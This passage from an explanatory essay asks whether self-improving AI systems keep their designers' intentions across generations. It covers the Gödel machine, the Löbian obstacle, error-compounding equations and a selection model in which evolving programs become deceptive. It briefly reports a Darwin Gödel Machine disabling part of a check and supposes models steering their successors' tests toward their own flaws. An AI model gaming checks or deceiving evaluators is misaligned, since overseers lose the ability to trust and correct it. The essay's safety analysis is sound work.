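A system could avoid relying on such signs by approving only successors it had proved to be improvements. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design, the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with a formal description of its hardware, its code, what is known about its environment, and the goal it must maximise. While it works, it searches for proofs, and it adopts a rewrite only when it has proved that switching to the new code now would serve the goal better than continuing to search.

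If the formal description is correct, a Gödel machine never adopts a change expected to serve its original goal less well. But it may be unable to prove that any change is useful, especially in a complicated environment. Someone also has to express the designers' intention as a formula. If the formula is wrong, a proof that a rewrite maximises it doesn't show that the rewrite does what the designers intended.

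In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further difficulty, the Löbian obstacle. Suppose a system will approve a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely. Both use the same proof system, T, and the successor takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. The original can't check all of these proofs beforehand, because it is building a smarter successor in order to find plans it couldn't find itself. It needs a general rule:

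If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.

Anyone who trusts T will accept this rule, but T can't prove it in general. According to Löb's theorem, if T can prove "if T proves S, then S", it can already prove S. So T can prove the rule only for actions it can already prove safe. If T could prove the rule for every statement, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and by the theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. A consistent proof system of this kind therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true, so the original can't approve in general a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

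Researchers have found several ways around the obstacle, each with a cost:

- **Use a weaker proof system in each successor.** If the original uses T plus an assumption that T is sound, it can approve a successor that uses T. The successor can then approve only something weaker than T. A system that starts with ten such layers of trust runs out after ten generations.
- **Leave the number of layers unspecified.** Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a method in which the guarantee covers some unstated number of further steps, and each generation relies on one step fewer. No generation knows that it is the last, but the guarantee is still weaker than the original goal.
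- **Use probabilities instead of proofs.** Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them over time. It learns to trust its own future judgments in the long run, but it is far too slow for practical use and doesn't guarantee how soon its judgments become reliable.
- **Check every proof as it arrives.** The original can accept a particular proof after following its steps, without assuming that all proofs in T are sound. But it then has to supervise its successor indefinitely.

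Gillen, who considers most current safety research approximately useless for the hardest problems, regards logical induction and the related work on "tiling agents" as good models of how a system changes as it reasons and modifies itself. (A tiling agent is one that can approve successors built on the same principles as itself.)

The Löbian obstacle doesn't prevent a system from building a faithful successor, or from having good evidence that it has done so, just as people can trust colleagues without formal proof. But without proof, some errors get through, so we need to know whether they shrink or build up over many generations.

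### Whether errors shrink over generations

Let d(t) be the distance between generation t and the designers' intention, with 0 for a perfect match. Each generation passes on a share k of the error it inherited and adds a new error, ε:

d(t+1) = k·d(t) + ε

If k is below 1, each generation corrects part of the inherited error. Like accuracy under repeated revision, the distance then approaches a limit that doesn't depend on where it started:

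d* = ε/(1 − k)

With k = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, each generation corrects a fifth of the inherited error and the distance settles at 0.25. The table compares two starting points at these values and adds a case with no correction.

| Generation | k = 0.8, starting at 0.10 | k = 0.8, starting at 0.40 | k = 1, starting at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
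| 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.60 |

The system that starts at 0.10 gets worse in every generation, even though each generation corrects a fifth of the inherited error. A fifth of 0.10 is 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 that each generation adds. When k = 1, the error grows by 0.05 every generation, without limit.

The values are only illustrative, but the equation shows a problem with the fourth premise. A generation removes more error than it adds only if (1 − k)d is greater than ε. As d gets smaller, there is less error to remove, so the condition eventually fails unless ε shrinks too. A line of successors can therefore approach a perfect match only if each generation gets better at avoiding new errors. This could happen if more capable systems build more carefully. But they might also make larger changes to their successors, which would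 create more opportunities for error.

The bowl comparison adds another condition, because a bowl has an edge. A line that starts inside the edge will still cross it if the point where its errors settle is outside. Suppose correction works as described only while the distance is below 0.20, and a system beyond that point no longer seeks correction. A line that starts at 0.10 crosses the edge in the fifth generation, when its distance is 0.2008.

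A single value of k can also hide differences between errors. Suppose the starting error of 0.10 consists of 0.08 that tests can detect and 0.02 that they can't. Each generation corrects 80% of the detectable error and then adds 0.04 to it, while the undetectable error grows by 0.01, uncorrected. After one generation the total has fallen to about 0.09. After ten, the detectable error is down to 0.05, but the undetectable error has reached 0.12 and the total is 0.17. Developers who relied on the tests would see the error fall and then level off. This is a simple version of Gillen's argument about testing.

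The equation overestimates the distance in one respect, because it treats every new error as pushing in the same direction. As in majority-vote training, errors in unrelated directions would partly cancel. With k = 0.8 and random errors of size 0.05, the typical distance settles at about 0.08 (0.05/√(1 − 0.8²)), so a line that started at 0.10 would improve slightly. With k = 1, the typical distance would still grow without limit, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of generations. The result therefore depends heavily on whether something pushes successive errors in the same direction.

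### Selection among successors

Competition for computing power could provide such a push. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), each AI program designs possible descendants, and a program's fitness is the amount of computing power people give it. Biological mutations are small and random, but an AI can redesign its descendants completely in one generation, so Harris replaces mutation with an endlessly branching tree of programs.

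A program's long-run success in this model depends on its whole line of descendants. Harris measures this with a "lineage exponent", the average factor by which the line grows per generation. Suppose a perfectly faithful line grows by 10% per generation and a less faithful line grows by 15%. If they start at the same size, the second is about nine times as large after 50 generations and 85 times as large after 100. The faithful line then makes up only about 1% of the population, even though all its successors have stayed faithful. So even if all four premises held for one line of systems, people could end up relying mostly on systems from other lines.

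In this model, fitness can fall, even to zero, because a program may design worse descendants. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy that only ever copies itself. The locked copies keep earlier gains from disappearing.

The same result can favour deception. Suppose people award up to 10 points of fitness for real usefulness, but a program can earn up to 3 more by misleading them. If programs can approach both maximums at once, average fitness approaches 13, which is possible only if both parts approach their maximums. Selection therefore produces programs that are as useful as possible and as deceptive as the evaluation rewards. Lowering the reward for deception, say from a maximum of 3 points to 1, could delay this outcome but doesn't prevent it.

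The assumption that both maximums can be reached together matters because selection might favour honesty if deception made programs less useful, or if honest programs were easier to improve. The model also leaves out communication between AIs and their ability to adapt their designs to what people do. The theorem describes the long run and doesn't give the number of generations the process would take.

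Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tasks instead of human judgment, which would make it harder for programs to succeed by misleading people. But objective tests can have loopholes too, as when a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine disabled part of a check. A high average fitness would also offer little protection if a single dangerous program could cause a catastrophe.

### The possibility of compounding

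In June 2026, Anthropic described both the hopeful and the worrying outcomes as possible for its own models. Future models might be aligned enough, and good enough at research, to find alignment methods that people have not discovered. If they couldn't, they might be wise enough to stop development, much as Salib expects of systems that can't align their successors. Or the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more common and harder to understand until people lose control.

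Error compounds when k is above 1, because each generation enlarges the error it inherits. This could happen if a slightly misaligned model chose training data or tests that favoured its own flaw. With k = 1.1 and the same ε of 0.05, a line that starts at 0.10 reaches about 1.06 after ten generations, compared with 0.23 when k = 0.8. The two lines would be hard to tell apart at first, since their distances after one generation are 0.16 and 0.13.

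Anthropic warns that people may be unable to build and verify the tools needed to tell which course they are on. It thinks it would be good to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that alignment research can keep up. It expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers did the same and each could verify that the others had done so.
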